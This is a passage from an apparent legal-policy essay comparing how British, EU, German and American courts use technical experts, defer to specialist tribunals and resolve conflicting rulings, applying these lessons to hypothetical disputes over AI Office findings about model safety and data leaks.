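| Neutral adviser | The judge | Everything if the adviser testifies, perhaps nothing if the advice is private | Everything, at least formally |
| Technically trained judge | A government or appointments body, before the dispute arises | Only what the judge reveals during the case | Everything, with the technical judge voting |
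| Specialist tribunal | A government or appointments body, before the dispute arises | The evidence, but not the members' own knowledge | Usually only questions of law, on a further appeal |

### Witnesses, advisers and trained judges

British and American courts rely mostly on experts chosen by the parties, and cross-examination can test them well. If the regulator's engineer says that eight hours was a realistic limit for the volunteers, the developer's lawyer can ask how long real attackers take. But each side looks for an expert whose views help its case, and the richer side can afford a longer search. English courts try to correct this by making an expert's duty to the court override any duty to the client. Judges in England and Australia can also question rival experts together, so that each has to answer the other immediately.

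American federal judges can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert must tell the parties the findings, and either side may question the expert under oath. Judges seldom use this power. In a survey that the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about one in five federal trial judges had ever appointed such an expert. When they did, the outcome almost always matched the expert's advice. Perhaps the experts were right, but a judge who has heard one neutral expert and two hired by the parties may also find it hard to side with a hired one.

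A judge can also take private advice from someone who gives no evidence, and the parties may never learn what the adviser said. English judges have long consulted experienced mariners, called assessors, in cases about collisions at sea. In *The Bow Spring* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that the judge should disclose the assessors' advice and let the parties comment on it. This takes a few extra days and removes most of the danger that a judge will rely on advice the parties had no chance to answer.

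Technically trained judges are common in patent law. At Europe's Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023, engineers and scientists sit as judges alongside lawyers. They can follow the evidence without having the technology explained to them, and they can notice when a witness dodges a question. But a chemist is little help in a dispute about neural networks, and knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. A judge appointed in 2020 for her knowledge of language models would have had to learn about agents since then. A court that picks an expert for each case can choose someone whose knowledge is up to date.

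### Kumar's proposal and He's reply

*Loper Bright* made this choice more pressing in the United States, because judges now have to interpret technical statutes without deferring to the regulator. Kumar (2025) warns in *Scientific and Technical Expertise After Loper Bright* that this could give judges more work or, worse, lead them to fall back on partisan preferences. Kumar wants Congress to let appeals courts hire neutral experts in administrative law cases, which should save judges time, improve their decisions and help them interpret statutes independently.

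Appeals courts need technical experts most, because they hear no witnesses and work from the regulator's file and the lawyers' briefs. Congress requires some challenges to start in an appeals court, as with one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, so no judge in those cases hears an expert testify.

Mingdong He's 2026 article, summarised by Legal Theory Blog, opposes placing technical experts inside courts. It argues that judges need to be able to assess an expert but don't need the expert's skill, so specialist knowledge should enter a case as evidence that one party offers and the other can test. The article also argues that neutrality has to come from the process rather than the person, because a court cannot confirm in advance that an expert is independent of the field in dispute. It says that anyone proposing a new expert office must first show that courts need it, and that nobody can show this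 where the experts and those being regulated are the same people.

Neutral experts are hard to find in AI because many of the people who understand the most capable models have worked for the companies that build them, taken their money or competed with them. Vetting experts is also hard. In 1996 an American judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four neutral scientists to assess whether the implants caused disease. About two years later, the scientists reported that the evidence did not show that the implants did. Lawyers for the women who were suing learned that one of the four had accepted money from a manufacturer while serving. The judge found no bias and kept the report.

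However, the lawyers could question those scientists under oath, the kind of process Mingdong He asks for. The objection therefore rules out private advice from a trusted insider but still allows a court-appointed expert who must publish findings and answer questions.

The demand that a party offer the evidence is less convincing. It works when both sides can pay for experts and choose to call them. In the British First-tier Tribunal case *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), which concerned a facial recognition company, the regulator called no witnesses. The company's only witness on the technology was its own chief lawyer, who had no IT qualifications. The tribunal had to build its account of a database of more than 20 billion images from that lawyer's testimony and the documents. Mingdong He's article insists that courts be able to obtain a defendant's technical records,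 but courts also need someone who can interpret them.

The Clearview case shows how testing can correct an estimate. In 2020 the company's chief executive estimated that 10% of its images included data on where they were taken. When the company later searched 3 billion images, it put the figure at 2%. A neutral expert could have asked for that search at the start.

The objection that a court's advisers would belong to the regulated field also applies to the witnesses the parties hire, so it gives no reason to prefer those witnesses. But it is fair to ask supporters of a permanent roster to show that courts need one. Trial judges can already appoint experts under Rule 706 and rarely do, and Congress should find out why before it pays for a roster. A pilot in one court, such as the D.C. Circuit, would show whether appeal judges want the help.

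Kumar's hope that experts would protect independent interpretation is the weakest part of the proposal, because judges who used to follow the regulator might follow the adviser instead. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the adviser to explaining what is already in the file. In the cyberattack case, the court could ask whether the regulator's statistics support its claim that chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 13 successes and four. It should not ask whether eight hours was long enough, because the answer would be new and untested evidence, or whether the result amounts to "dangerous help", because that is a question of law. The court should put its questions in writing and give both sides two weeks to comment on the answers.

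### How British courts and tribunals defer to each other

Britain makes heavy use of specialist tribunals. If the privacy regulator fines a company, the company can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. With permission, either side can then take a point of law to the Upper Tribunal, the Court of Appeal and finally the Supreme Court. Each of these bodies has to decide how far to trust the one below.

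The courts show tribunals considerable deference. In *Jones* (2013), a man ran into traffic to kill himself, and the crash badly injured the driver of a gritting lorry. The driver could claim public compensation only if the man had committed a "crime of violence". The First-tier Tribunal held that he had not, the Court of Appeal disagreed, and the Supreme Court restored the tribunal's decision. Lord Hope said that tribunals should take the lead in developing a consistent approach to such questions. Lord Carnwath added that the line between law and fact depends partly on which body is better placed to decide the question.

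That approach would suit a phrase such as "reasonable and adequate safeguards", whose meaning a tribunal with engineers on its panel could work out over dozens of cases. It also gives parties less reason to present every complaint as a question of law, since doing so no longer guarantees a fresh review.

Parliament has gone further and made some tribunal decisions almost final. When both tribunals refused permission to appeal, the losing party could ask the High Court to review the second refusal. In *Cart* (2011), the Supreme Court allowed such reviews only if the case raised an important point of principle or practice, or there was some other compelling reason. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 then ended these reviews except for a few defects, such as bad faith or a fundamental breach of natural justice.

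The government had estimated that only about 3% of these reviews succeeded, but most were immigration cases, so the figure is weak evidence about technical appeals. If the First-tier Tribunal misread an AI statute in a developer's case and both tribunals refused permission to appeal, the mistake would normally stand without a court reviewing it. Such mistakes tend to happen when a statute is new, so an AI law should give a right of appeal on points of law for its first few years.

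How far a tribunal defers to the regulator depends on the statute. The First-tier Tribunal can review the privacy regulator's findings of fact and decide that the regulator should have used its discretion differently. It did both in the 2021 case of Doorstep Dispensaree, a London pharmacy that had left patients' papers in unlocked crates in a yard. The tribunal cut the fine from £275,000 to £92,000, partly because the regulator had greatly overestimated the number of documents. The Court of Appeal later accepted that a tribunal deciding afresh may still give weight to the regulator's reasons.

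### The change in telecoms appeals

The Competition Appeal Tribunal, whose members include economists and accountants, used to decide appeals against the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, "on the merits", which meant asking whether Ofcom was right. Since the Digital Economy Act 2017, it has had to apply the principles of judicial review, which roughly means asking whether Ofcom acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. Ministers argued that merits appeals were slow and expensive and encouraged companies to contest every major decision.

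Two cases illustrate the difference, though they involved different disputes. Ofcom had ordered BT to rent its rivals "dark fibre", optical cable without BT's equipment attached. In 2017, under the old standard, the tribunal examined how Ofcom had defined the markets, found errors and set the order aside. In 2022, under the new standard, the network builder CityFibre challenged Ofcom's decision to let BT's network business offer discounts to large customers, and lost. CityFibre might have lost a merits appeal too.

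There is little other evidence on the effects. A proper comparison would cover the number, cost and length of appeals, and how often Ofcom lost, before and after 2017. The results would still be hard to interpret, because companies stop bringing appeals they expect to lose and Ofcom may take more risks. EU law also made the change less clear-cut at first, because it required telecoms appeal bodies to take the merits "duly into account" while it applied in Britain.

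Parliament has nevertheless followed the same model in newer technology laws. Appeals under the Online Safety Act 2023 go to the Upper Tribunal, which decides them on judicial review principles. The Competition Appeal Tribunal applies the same principles to most challenges under the 2024 digital markets law, but companies can appeal fines under that law on the merits.

Legislators who limit an AI appeal panel to judicial review will pay for expert members and then stop them from using much of their expertise. An engineer on the panel can still notice that a regulator overlooked an obvious test. But if she thinks the regulator ran the right test and misread the result, she can intervene only if the mistake was irrational or close to it. For decisions with large and lasting effects, such as withdrawing a model, a merits appeal confined to the disputed technical findings makes better use of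 her expertise. For routine decisions, an ordinary court could apply judicial review just as well.

### Clearview's four years in the tribunals

Clearview copies photographs of faces from the internet and turns each face into a list of numbers. Police forces and security agencies outside Britain upload a photograph to search for similar faces. In May 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice over its use of British residents' images, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

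Clearview denied breaking the law and argued that British privacy law did not apply to it. The First-tier Tribunal first considered whether the law applied. One judge and two other members heard that question over three days in November 2022 and allowed the appeal in October 2023. They agreed that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people's behaviour in Britain, but held that work for foreign governments fell outside the law. The judge apologised for the delay, citing other judicial duties and the complexity and novelty of the issues.

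The regulator got permission to appeal only in January 2025, as 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* records. Nine months later, three Upper Tribunal judges reversed the decision. Their judgment, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), gives "behavioural monitoring" a broad meaning that can cover software that collects, sorts and stores faces for possible later use, even if no human is watching. The judges sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law.

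Clearview then appealed again. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the Court of Appeal listed the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. The court has to decide whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its work "relates to" monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the law. It had apparently not ruled by early December, so more than four and a half years after the fine, it was still undecided whether Clearview broke the law. Clearview's database was growing by an estimated 75 million images a day when the case began.

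Technical experts could have done little to shorten this dispute. The bodies relied on the same facts about the database, as found by the First-tier Tribunal, but disagreed about what a statute covers. That tribunal's rules allow it to ask for a case, or a single preliminary issue, to go straight to the Upper Tribunal. If the jurisdiction question had gone there in 2022, the parties might have had the answer in 2023 instead of 2025. An AI statute could make such a transfer the default when a case depends on an untested legal point.

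The layers of appeal also affect how a regulator behaves in other cases. *London calling*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, says it is unsurprising that the privacy regulator has been settling cases to avoid appeals that consume so many resources. Settlements save money but leave the law as unclear as before.

### Whether a neural network is a computer program

The second case concerns a system from the company Emotional Perception that recommends music and other files likely to produce a similar emotional response. It uses an artificial neural network, a model that adjusts itself during training until its outputs come close to the desired ones. British law follows the European Patent Convention, which excludes "programs for computers … as such" from patents. The company's patent application has received five decisions so far.

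| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Patent office hearing officer | Excluded as a computer program |
| November 2023 | High Court | Not excluded |
| July 2024 | Court of Appeal | Excluded |
| February 2026 | Supreme Court | Not excluded on that ground, and sent back |
| By October 2026 | Patent office hearing officer | Refused again |

A hearing officer at the UK patent office first refused Emotional Perception's application, as JUVE Patent's *Emotional Perception and 8 New Square reopen AI case at Supreme Court* reports. Eight days after the High Court reversed that refusal, the office changed its practice in *Examination of patent applications involving artificial neural networks (ANN)* (UKIPO, 2023). The Court of Appeal then agreed with the hearing officer that the system made no technical contribution, as SCL's *Neural network configurations make Emotional return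 to identification as programs* (2024) explains. Companies that had filed applications under the new practice could no longer rely on it.

The UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) holds that a neural network is a program because it is a set of instructions for manipulating data, whatever hardware runs it. On this point the judges adopted the hearing officer's description of how a network works. But they held that the invention as a whole is not excluded from patent protection, because the network must run on a physical computer and even ordinary hardware is enough.

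To reach that result, the Supreme Court abandoned a test that English courts had used for almost 20 years. It preferred the approach of the European Patent Office's boards of appeal, which include technically trained members. The boards' decisions do not bind British courts, but the justices said British courts should follow them unless convinced that a decision is wrong or beyond reasonable disagreement. This kind of deference is largely meant to keep rulings consistent, since the same convention applies in dozens of countries.

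The new approach requires an extra step that filters out features which add nothing to an invention's technical character. Nobody had applied this step in Britain, and the Supreme Court had not heard the views of the patent office or specialist judges on it, so the justices returned the application to the hearing officer instead of deciding it themselves. By October he had refused it again. World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’* reports that the hearing officer considers his reasoning consistent with the Supreme Court's ruling, while the company's counsel attacked the office's "archaic thinking".

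Technical training did not stop the judges from disagreeing about which legal test to use. Colin Birss, who wrote the Court of Appeal's decision, is a patent specialist with a science degree, and the Supreme Court panel that overruled him included a former patent judge. The Supreme Court's decision to send the case back is still a good model for AI disputes. A top court can settle the test and let a technical body apply it first, provided that the body works quickly. Eight months was reasonable here, but the company has spent more than four years on the application and could appeal again.

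### Boards of appeal in the European Union

Several EU agencies have a kind of specialist tribunal called a board of appeal. A company that loses before the agency can go to the General Court only after appealing to the board. The chemicals agency's board, for example, has a chair, a legally qualified member and a technically qualified one.

A dispute about an electricity cable determined how closely these boards must review agency decisions. Aquind wanted to build a private cable between England and France and asked for an exemption from some EU rules. The British and French regulators could not agree, so the decision passed to the EU's energy agency, ACER, which refused the exemption in June 2018. ACER's board of appeal rejected Aquind's challenge four months later, after checking the complex technical points only for manifest errors.

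In 2020 the General Court annulled the board's decision, and in March 2023 the Court of Justice agreed. Legislators had put experts on the board so that it could examine technical assessments fully. The General Court reviews such assessments with restraint, so if the board did the same, Aquind would get only a limited review at both stages, and no independent body would examine the substance closely.

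In *BASF Grenzach* (2019), a chemicals case, the General Court held that a board conducting a full review has to decide whether the company's arguments reveal an error. The board therefore examines the points the company raises rather than repeating the agency's work, which keeps the task manageable. In the cyberattack case, a board with engineers could decide that the volunteers should have had 24 hours, a question that the General Court would leave to the Commission.

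The drawback is a narrower path to the Court of Justice, because cases that a board has examined face the filter, which only two of 36 further appeals passed in 2025. In September 2024 lawmakers extended the filter to the boards of six more bodies, including ACER. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, one of the two appeals that passed was a contract dispute, a category the filter now also covers. At most one of the two therefore came from a board. Of all 156 appeals that the Court of Justice closed in 2025, 24 led it to set aside the General Court's decision.

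### Whether the AI Office should have a board

Technical experts inside a court or appeal body could re-examine the test behind a disputed finding. Under the current rules, no independent engineer does this. A developer that disputes a technical finding goes straight to judges, who look only for serious errors.

A board could even save time. Suppose it had four months to decide, the limit for ACER's board, and the General Court then took 16 months, its average in 2025 if 404 nearly identical cases are counted as one. The board would add four months to every dispute but save 16 in each one that ended there, so it would reduce the total time if it ended more than a quarter of them. An AI case would probably take the General Court longer than average, which would lower that threshold. But developers have strong reasons to go on to court when the dispute is over their main product, and four months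 would be a demanding deadline for a full technical review.

The legal obstacle is larger, because the AI Office is a department of the Commission and its formal decisions about models are the Commission's. The EU treaties let lawmakers attach special appeal procedures to the decisions of agencies and similar bodies, but contain no such provision for the Commission. Lawmakers would probably have to turn the AI Office into a separate agency first. Case law going back to *Meroni* (1958) limits how much policy discretion they could give the agency, and deciding how much risk is acceptable involves a lot of that discretion.

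Alternatively, a separate testing agency could make the technical findings, a board could hear challenges to them, and the Commission could decide what to do about the model. Setting this up would take years, and the AI Office has so few contested findings that nobody can say whether a board would have enough to do. The new bodies would also compete with the AI Office, the scientific panel and the developers for scarce engineers.

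For now, the Commission could get much of the benefit by changing its own procedure. When a developer disputes a test, an expert whom neither side employs could check the method and the data before the Commission decides. The expert's written report should go to both sides and into the file, where the General Court can read it. Members of the scientific panel could do this if they had not worked on the case or on the alert that started it.

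If lawmakers later create a board, they will have to decide whether an appeal suspends the regulator's decision. An appeal to the chemicals agency's board suspends the decision automatically, but an appeal to ACER's board does not. Automatic suspension would let a developer keep a dangerous model on sale for months by filing an appeal. The board should be able to suspend an order to withdraw a model, but only after the developer has shown that the finding behind it is seriously doubtful.

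## Handling conflicting answers from regulators and courts

A designer should plan for three kinds of conflict between the bodies that decide questions about AI. Two bodies may decide the same question differently, as when the AI Office finds a model's safeguards sound and a German court awards a hospital damages because it finds them weak. One body may refuse to accept another's answer even though the law requires it to. Or a later ruling may remove the basis for an earlier one, as when the General Court annuls a Commission decision after a national court has relied on it.

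### Patents that were infringed but invalid

German patent law shows how two courts working side by side can contradict each other. A patent owner sues for infringement in a regional court, where the three judges are lawyers. The accused company can't use the patent's invalidity as a defense there and must challenge the patent separately, either in the Federal Patent Court or by filing an opposition at the patent office. Under the Patent Act, three of the five judges who rule on validity have technical training. Nobody can infringe an invalid patent, so if the regional court bans a product and the Patent Court later cancels the patent, the ban was wrong from the start.

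*Invalid but Infringed?* (Cremers, Gaessler and colleagues, 2016) covers 3,279 infringement cases filed between 2000 and 2008 in the three regional courts that hear about 90% of such disputes. In 1,248 disputes, the patent's validity was also challenged and the infringement case ended first. In 145 of these (11.6%), the regional court found infringement and the patent was later wholly or partly invalidated. Half of the 1,248 infringement cases settled and many challengers withdrew, so the share rises to 41% among disputes with rulings on both infringement and validity.

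The study's figures also include 224 cases in which a ruling on validity followed a finding of infringement. The patent was at least partly invalidated in 145 of them, or about two in three. That rate is a poor guide to patents in general, because these are the disputes that the parties could not settle. In 71 of the 145, the patent was only partly invalidated, so the infringed part may have survived.

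The median gap between the contradictory rulings was 14 months when the Patent Court cancelled the patent and 34 months when a patent office did. The owner could enforce the ban during that time. The regional court could stay a case but did so only if the patent was overwhelmingly likely to be cancelled. Its judges had to guess how likely that was, usually without technical training and before the Patent Court had expressed any view.

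Splitting the questions also discouraged companies from challenging patents. Accused companies challenged the patent's validity in 37.8% of the German cases, compared with 71.6% in Britain, where one court decides both questions. In Germany, large companies were about 11 percentage points more likely than the smallest ones to go to the Patent Court, but Cremers and colleagues found no such difference in Britain. The split may not explain the whole gap between the countries, because the British sample has only 299 cases and the high cost of British patent litigation attracts a different mix of disputes.

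The usual argument for the split is that a specialised court makes fewer mistakes about validity. The study assumes this advantage in its economic model but does not measure it, so the drawbacks of the German design are better documented than its benefits.

Those costs could be higher for AI. A mistaken 14-month ban takes up a small part of a patent's life, which can be 20 years, but it could cover an AI model's whole time on sale, because a developer may replace the model within those 14 months. The effect on small companies probably applies to AI too. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model might have to defend itself in a German court while challenging an AI Office finding in Luxembourg, and it may be able to afford only one.

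### Narrowing the gap

Germany tried to solve the problem by having the technical court give its view earlier. Since 1 May 2022 (the date given in Mondaq's *Closing the Injunction Gap*), the Patent Court has been supposed to give a preliminary view of the patent within six months of the owner receiving the challenge. It sends this view to the regional court, which can then decide whether to wait.

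The reform has helped, but its six-month period for the preliminary view is a target, not a deadline. ip fray's *Latest Munich SEP injunction shows failure of 2021 patent “reform”* (2024) describes a dispute between the patent owner Atlas Global and the router maker TP-Link. TP-Link challenged the patent in September 2023, but Atlas Global did not officially receive the challenge until two months later, so the target date became 7 May 2024. The Munich court banned the disputed products on 16 May without having received the preliminary view. The article compares the reform to what programmers call a "race condition", in which one process relies on another to finish in time without checking that it has. Even so, according to the article, many courts have stayed cases they would not have stayed before the reform.

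The six-month target does not apply to oppositions at patent offices, where Cremers and colleagues found the longest gaps. The final ruling on validity also still comes late. Chambers' *Life Sciences and Pharma IP Litigation 2025* (2025) reports that the Patent Court holds its hearing 18 to 24 months after the patent owner receives the challenge, so the regional court regularly rules first.

At the Unified Patent Court, Europe's newer patent court, a local division that receives both an infringement claim and a challenge to validity may keep them together or send the challenge to the central division. The patent attorneys Mewburn Ellis report that the judges nearly always keep them together. A&O Shearman's *Is there a trend towards bifurcation at the UPC* explains that divisions have sent a challenge to the central division when it already had a similar one. Citing the court's annual report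 for 2025, ip fray (2026) reports that infringement cases there took 398 days on average from filing to decision. The same judges can therefore often decide both infringement and validity before the German Patent Court would have held its hearing on validity.

A new court can also create new conflicts. In November 2025, Germany's patent court, the Bundespatentgericht (2025), had a case before it in which largely the same challenges to a patent were also pending at the Unified Patent Court. The patent's owner asked the German judges to wait.

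The United States instead changed the order of the decisions. Since 2012, a company accused of patent infringement has been able to ask the patent office to re-examine whether the patent is valid. Cremers and colleagues note that the office usually finishes before the court, and that the court normally waits for it. This order suits AI disputes in which a damages claim depends on one technical finding, as long as the court limits how long it waits. The menthol cigarette cases show the risk of waiting without a limit.

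### The bond-buying dispute

The second conflict is more serious because setting a timetable cannot resolve it. In 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) began buying government bonds to raise inflation to just under 2%. By November 2019 the purchases had reached about €2.1 trillion. A group of Germans complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the ECB had moved from monetary policy, which the EU controls, into economic policy, which the member states mostly control.

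The German judges asked the Court of Justice, which answered in *Weiss* (2018). It checked only whether the ECB had made a "manifest" error or gone "manifestly" beyond what was necessary, and found that the ECB had stayed within its powers.

In May 2020 the German court refused to accept that answer. The Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) explains that the Court of Justice had ignored the programme's economic effects, for example on savers, tenants and failing companies. The German court said the light standard "allows the ECB to gradually expand its competences on its own authority". It gave the ECB three months to show that it had weighed those effects, or Germany's central bank would have to leave the programme.

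The Court of Justice replied within three days that only it may declare that an EU institution has broken EU law, and the Commission's president said much the same, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*. The practical dispute ended after the ECB allowed the German government and parliament to see confidential documents. Both said they were satisfied, and the purchases continued. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 and closed them that December, after the government promised to respect the Court of Justice's authority.

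Poland's Constitutional Court went further in 2021, rejecting the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union on judicial independence and telling Polish authorities not to apply it. On 18 December 2025, in *Commission v Poland*, the Court of Justice held that Poland had broken EU law. By then the Polish government agreed with every complaint. The Court of Justice also said that national courts may not rule definitively on the limits of the EU's powers. A constitutional court with doubts must refer them to the Court of Justice, and must ask again if it thinks an earlier answer overlooked its country's national identity. The German court had asked only once before rejecting the answer. Germany was not a party to the Polish case, but the same reasoning would apply to it.

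Two months later, in *Petlichev*, a Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated its clear rule that a trial judge who has asked it a question must disregard the constitutional court if that court refuses to give effect to the answer. Following this rule requires the judge to defy the highest court in the country.

### Whether light review provokes resistance

The bond dispute suggests that when a court barely checks a regulator, other courts may reject its answer. The German judges cited the light standard of review as a reason for their refusal. Their remedy also supports this, since they demanded reasons from the ECB rather than an end to the purchases, and those reasons were enough to settle the dispute.

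Part of the same German ruling counts against this lesson. EU law also forbids the ECB to finance governments, and the Federal Constitutional Court had "considerable concerns" about how the Court of Justice had reviewed that point. The Court of Justice had not tested the programme's safeguards against contrary evidence. The German judges accepted its answer anyway, since the ECB might have observed the safeguards. In 2016 they had accepted a light review of an earlier bond programme, which the ECB never used. Other national courts have defied the Court of Justice for different reasons. A Czech refusal in 2012 concerned pensions, a Danish one in 2016 age discrimination, and the Polish one control over judges.

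Light review therefore doesn't always provoke resistance, and resistance often has other causes. In the German case, the light standard did the most harm when applied to the limits of the ECB's powers, in a programme worth trillions. The narrower lesson for judges who review the AI Office is that they can leave it some room to decide how long a test should last, but should decide for themselves whether the Act allows it to ban the model, and say which evidence they checked. One dispute about monetary policy is weak evidence for this advice, and few constitutional courts will care as much about a chatbot, but explaining what the court checked takes little effort.

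### Regulators whose fields overlap

Regulators can also contradict each other before any court is involved. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining users' accounts with data from other websites and apps unless the users freely agreed. It treated the practice as an abuse of market power, largely because the practice broke EU privacy law. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, objected that privacy authorities enforce that law, and that Ireland's authority takes the lead for Meta.

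In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice allowed a competition authority to decide a privacy question if it needs the answer for its own case. The authority must first check whether a privacy authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or a similar practice. If so, it may not contradict that ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. It must consult the privacy authorities if it is unsure what an earlier ruling covers, if they are already investigating, or if nobody is investigating and it believes the practice is unlawful. They must reply within a reasonable time, and if they don't reply or don't object, the competition authority can continue.

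The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German and Irish privacy authorities in 2018, and none had objected. Meta finally withdrew its appeal in October 2024.

The judgment has two weaknesses as a model for AI. It doesn't define a "reasonable time", so an authority that goes ahead after three months may face an argument that it should have waited for six. It also gives an advantage to whichever body decides first. If one authority quickly accepts a company's explanation, a more thorough authority may be unable to reject it later. A statute can reduce both problems by setting a deadline for replies and letting a second authority depart from a ruling when it has important new evidence.

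### Who may challenge a binding answer

Sometimes one body's answer formally binds another. Europe's national privacy authorities work together through the European Data Protection Board, which settles their disagreements. In December 2020 the Irish authority proposed a decision against WhatsApp, and other countries' authorities objected to parts of it. In July 2021 the Board told the Irish authority to find additional infringements and raise the fine. It also ruled on a partly technical question, deciding that data WhatsApp had scrambled so that nobody could exactly reverse it still counted as personal data. In August the Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million.

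WhatsApp challenged the fine in Ireland and the Board's decision in the General Court. The General Court refused to hear the case, reasoning that only the Irish decision applied directly to WhatsApp. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union reversed that ruling in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* and set out two separate requirements.

The act must be open to challenge, which means that it binds someone other than the body that issued it and states that body's final position. The Board's decision qualified because it bound the national authorities, even though they still had to act on it. The act must also directly concern the company that sues, by changing the company's legal position and leaving the body that applies the act no choice. The Irish authority could still set the exact amount of the fine, but it could not change the Board's findings.

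Under the judgment, if a national case depends on whether an EU body's decision is valid and the EU courts are hearing a challenge to that decision, the national court should normally pause its case until they give a final ruling. It can instead ask the Court of Justice whether the decision is valid. If both EU courts then have the question before them, the Court of Justice can pause its own case and let the General Court rule first.

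WhatsApp had two months to sue, counted from the day the Board published the decision on its website. A company in the same position can no longer argue that its right to sue was doubtful, so if it misses the deadline, the *TWD* rule will probably prevent it from challenging the decision in a national court.

The ruling came four and a half years after the Board's decision and settled only that WhatsApp may sue. The General Court still has to decide whether the Board was right.

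### An AI Office finding that other bodies need

Suppose the AI Office sends a model 10,000 prompts, and 30 of the replies contain real patients' medical records from the model's training data. The Commission formally decides that the developer has broken the AI Act. A national privacy authority wants to know whether the developer also broke privacy law, and a patient sues the developer in Germany for damages.

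The AI Act does not say whether either body must accept the AI Office's finding. The Court of Justice based the *Meta* rules and the duty to stay on the treaties' general duty of cooperation, so both probably apply here:

| State of the AI Office's work | Privacy authority | Damages court |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Accepts the breach of the AI Act and applies privacy law itself | Does not contradict the decision, and asks the Court of Justice if it doubts that the decision is valid |
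| Decision under challenge in the General Court | Consults the Office and avoids relying on the disputed finding alone | Normally stays the case, or asks about validity |
| Investigation under way | Consults the Office and asks whether to wait | Considers a short stay |
| No investigation | Consults the Office, and continues if it gets no objection or no timely reply | Decides on the parties' evidence |

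The privacy authority has the strongest reason to keep some independence. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, so the Commission should not be able to decide alone that 30 leaks in 10,000 replies are lawful under privacy law. But the authority gains nothing by contesting the count of 30 unless it has run a better test.

If the count bound the privacy authority, as the Board's decision bound the Irish one, the *WhatsApp* judgment would support a direct court challenge by the developer. If the count is only evidence, the developer has to dispute it before the privacy authority or the German court. The danger is a finding that has no formal effect but that everybody treats as settled. For example, the Commission might close its case after the developer promises to add a filter. The developer would then have no penalty to challenge,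 yet the patient's lawyers would quote the count of 30 as established fact.

### Choosing a rule

EU competition law makes some regulators' decisions binding on courts. Under Article 16 of Regulation 1/2003, a national court may not contradict a Commission decision on the same conduct. A separate directive makes a national authority's final finding of infringement conclusive for damages claims in that country, and at least initial evidence in others. The claimant must still prove the loss. In *Gasorba* (2017), the Court of Justice held that when the Commission closes a case by accepting commitments, a national court may still examine the conduct but must take the Commission's preliminary view into account. The same approach would be sensible for the promised filter.

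The United States reaches a similar result through the rule that a party may not reargue an issue it has already lost. In *B&B Hardware v. Hargis* (2015), the trademark office's appeal board found the names "Sealtite" and "Sealtight" confusingly similar, and a jury later found the opposite. The Supreme Court held that the board's finding can bind a court if the issue is the same and the usual conditions are met, including a fair chance to contest it. After *McLaughlin*, trial courts need not adopt a regulator's reading of a statute, but the decision does not stop them from treating a contested finding of fact as settled between the parties.

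An AI statute could say:

A regulator's final finding about what a model did binds the developer in later cases if the developer had the test data, could have challenged the finding in court, and had good reason to do so. Anyone who could not have challenged the finding can still dispute it in later cases.

The last sentence protects the patient. If the AI Office had found no leaks, the patient should be free to bring better evidence, because they would have had no chance to dispute the test.

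A duty to stay prevents contradictions while the first body is still working, but it can delay the rest of the case, so it should cover only the disputed finding. While the General Court examines the AI Office's test, the German judge can establish whether the patient's record was in the training data and what harm the leak caused. The statute should also set a date on which the judge reconsiders the stay, so that nobody has to prove the other court has become too slow.

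Giving both questions to one court prevents conflicting answers. The Omnibus did something similar when it put a developer's model and most of the systems built on it under the AI Office, whose decisions can be challenged in the EU's courts. EU lawmakers can't easily extend this to damages claims, which belong in national courts. A single country can combine the two questions much more easily. Judges at the Unified Patent Court, who can choose whether to hear patent infringement and validity together, tend to do so.

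None of these rules covers every later correction, so some judgments will need reopening. Britain's Supreme Court faced this problem in *Virgin Atlantic v Zodiac* (2013). English judges had ruled in a final judgment that Virgin's patent was valid and that Zodiac's aircraft seats infringed it, and Virgin claimed more than £49 million. The European Patent Office then retroactively removed the infringed parts of the patent. The Supreme Court held that Zodiac could rely on the removal because no court had yet fixed the damages. Zodiac would have found it much harder to recover the money if it had already paid.

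EU law seldom requires courts to reopen final judgments. In *Kapferer* (2006), the Court of Justice held that a national court need not do so merely because the judgment conflicts with EU law. Regulators have a wider duty. In *Kühne & Heitz* (2004), a Dutch exporter had lost a dispute about the customs classification of chicken parts, and a later ruling in another case showed that it had been right. The Court held that the authority had to review its decision because national law allowed it to, the exporter had lost in a top court that never referred the question to the Court of Justice, and the exporter had complained as soon as it learned of the new ruling. The procedure that corrected the flight-delay answer in October 2026 avoids such reopening by making the national court wait while a review is under way.

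An AI statute should treat orders still in force differently from payments already made. If the General Court annuls the finding behind a ban, the developer should be able to have the ban lifted at any time, because keeping it protects nobody's settled expectations. But a person who has received damages needs to know when the developer can no longer reclaim them. A deadline of one year after the annulment would give the developer time to seek repayment, and the court could refuse it if the developer had never challenged the finding.

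## Fitting the procedure to the speed of AI development

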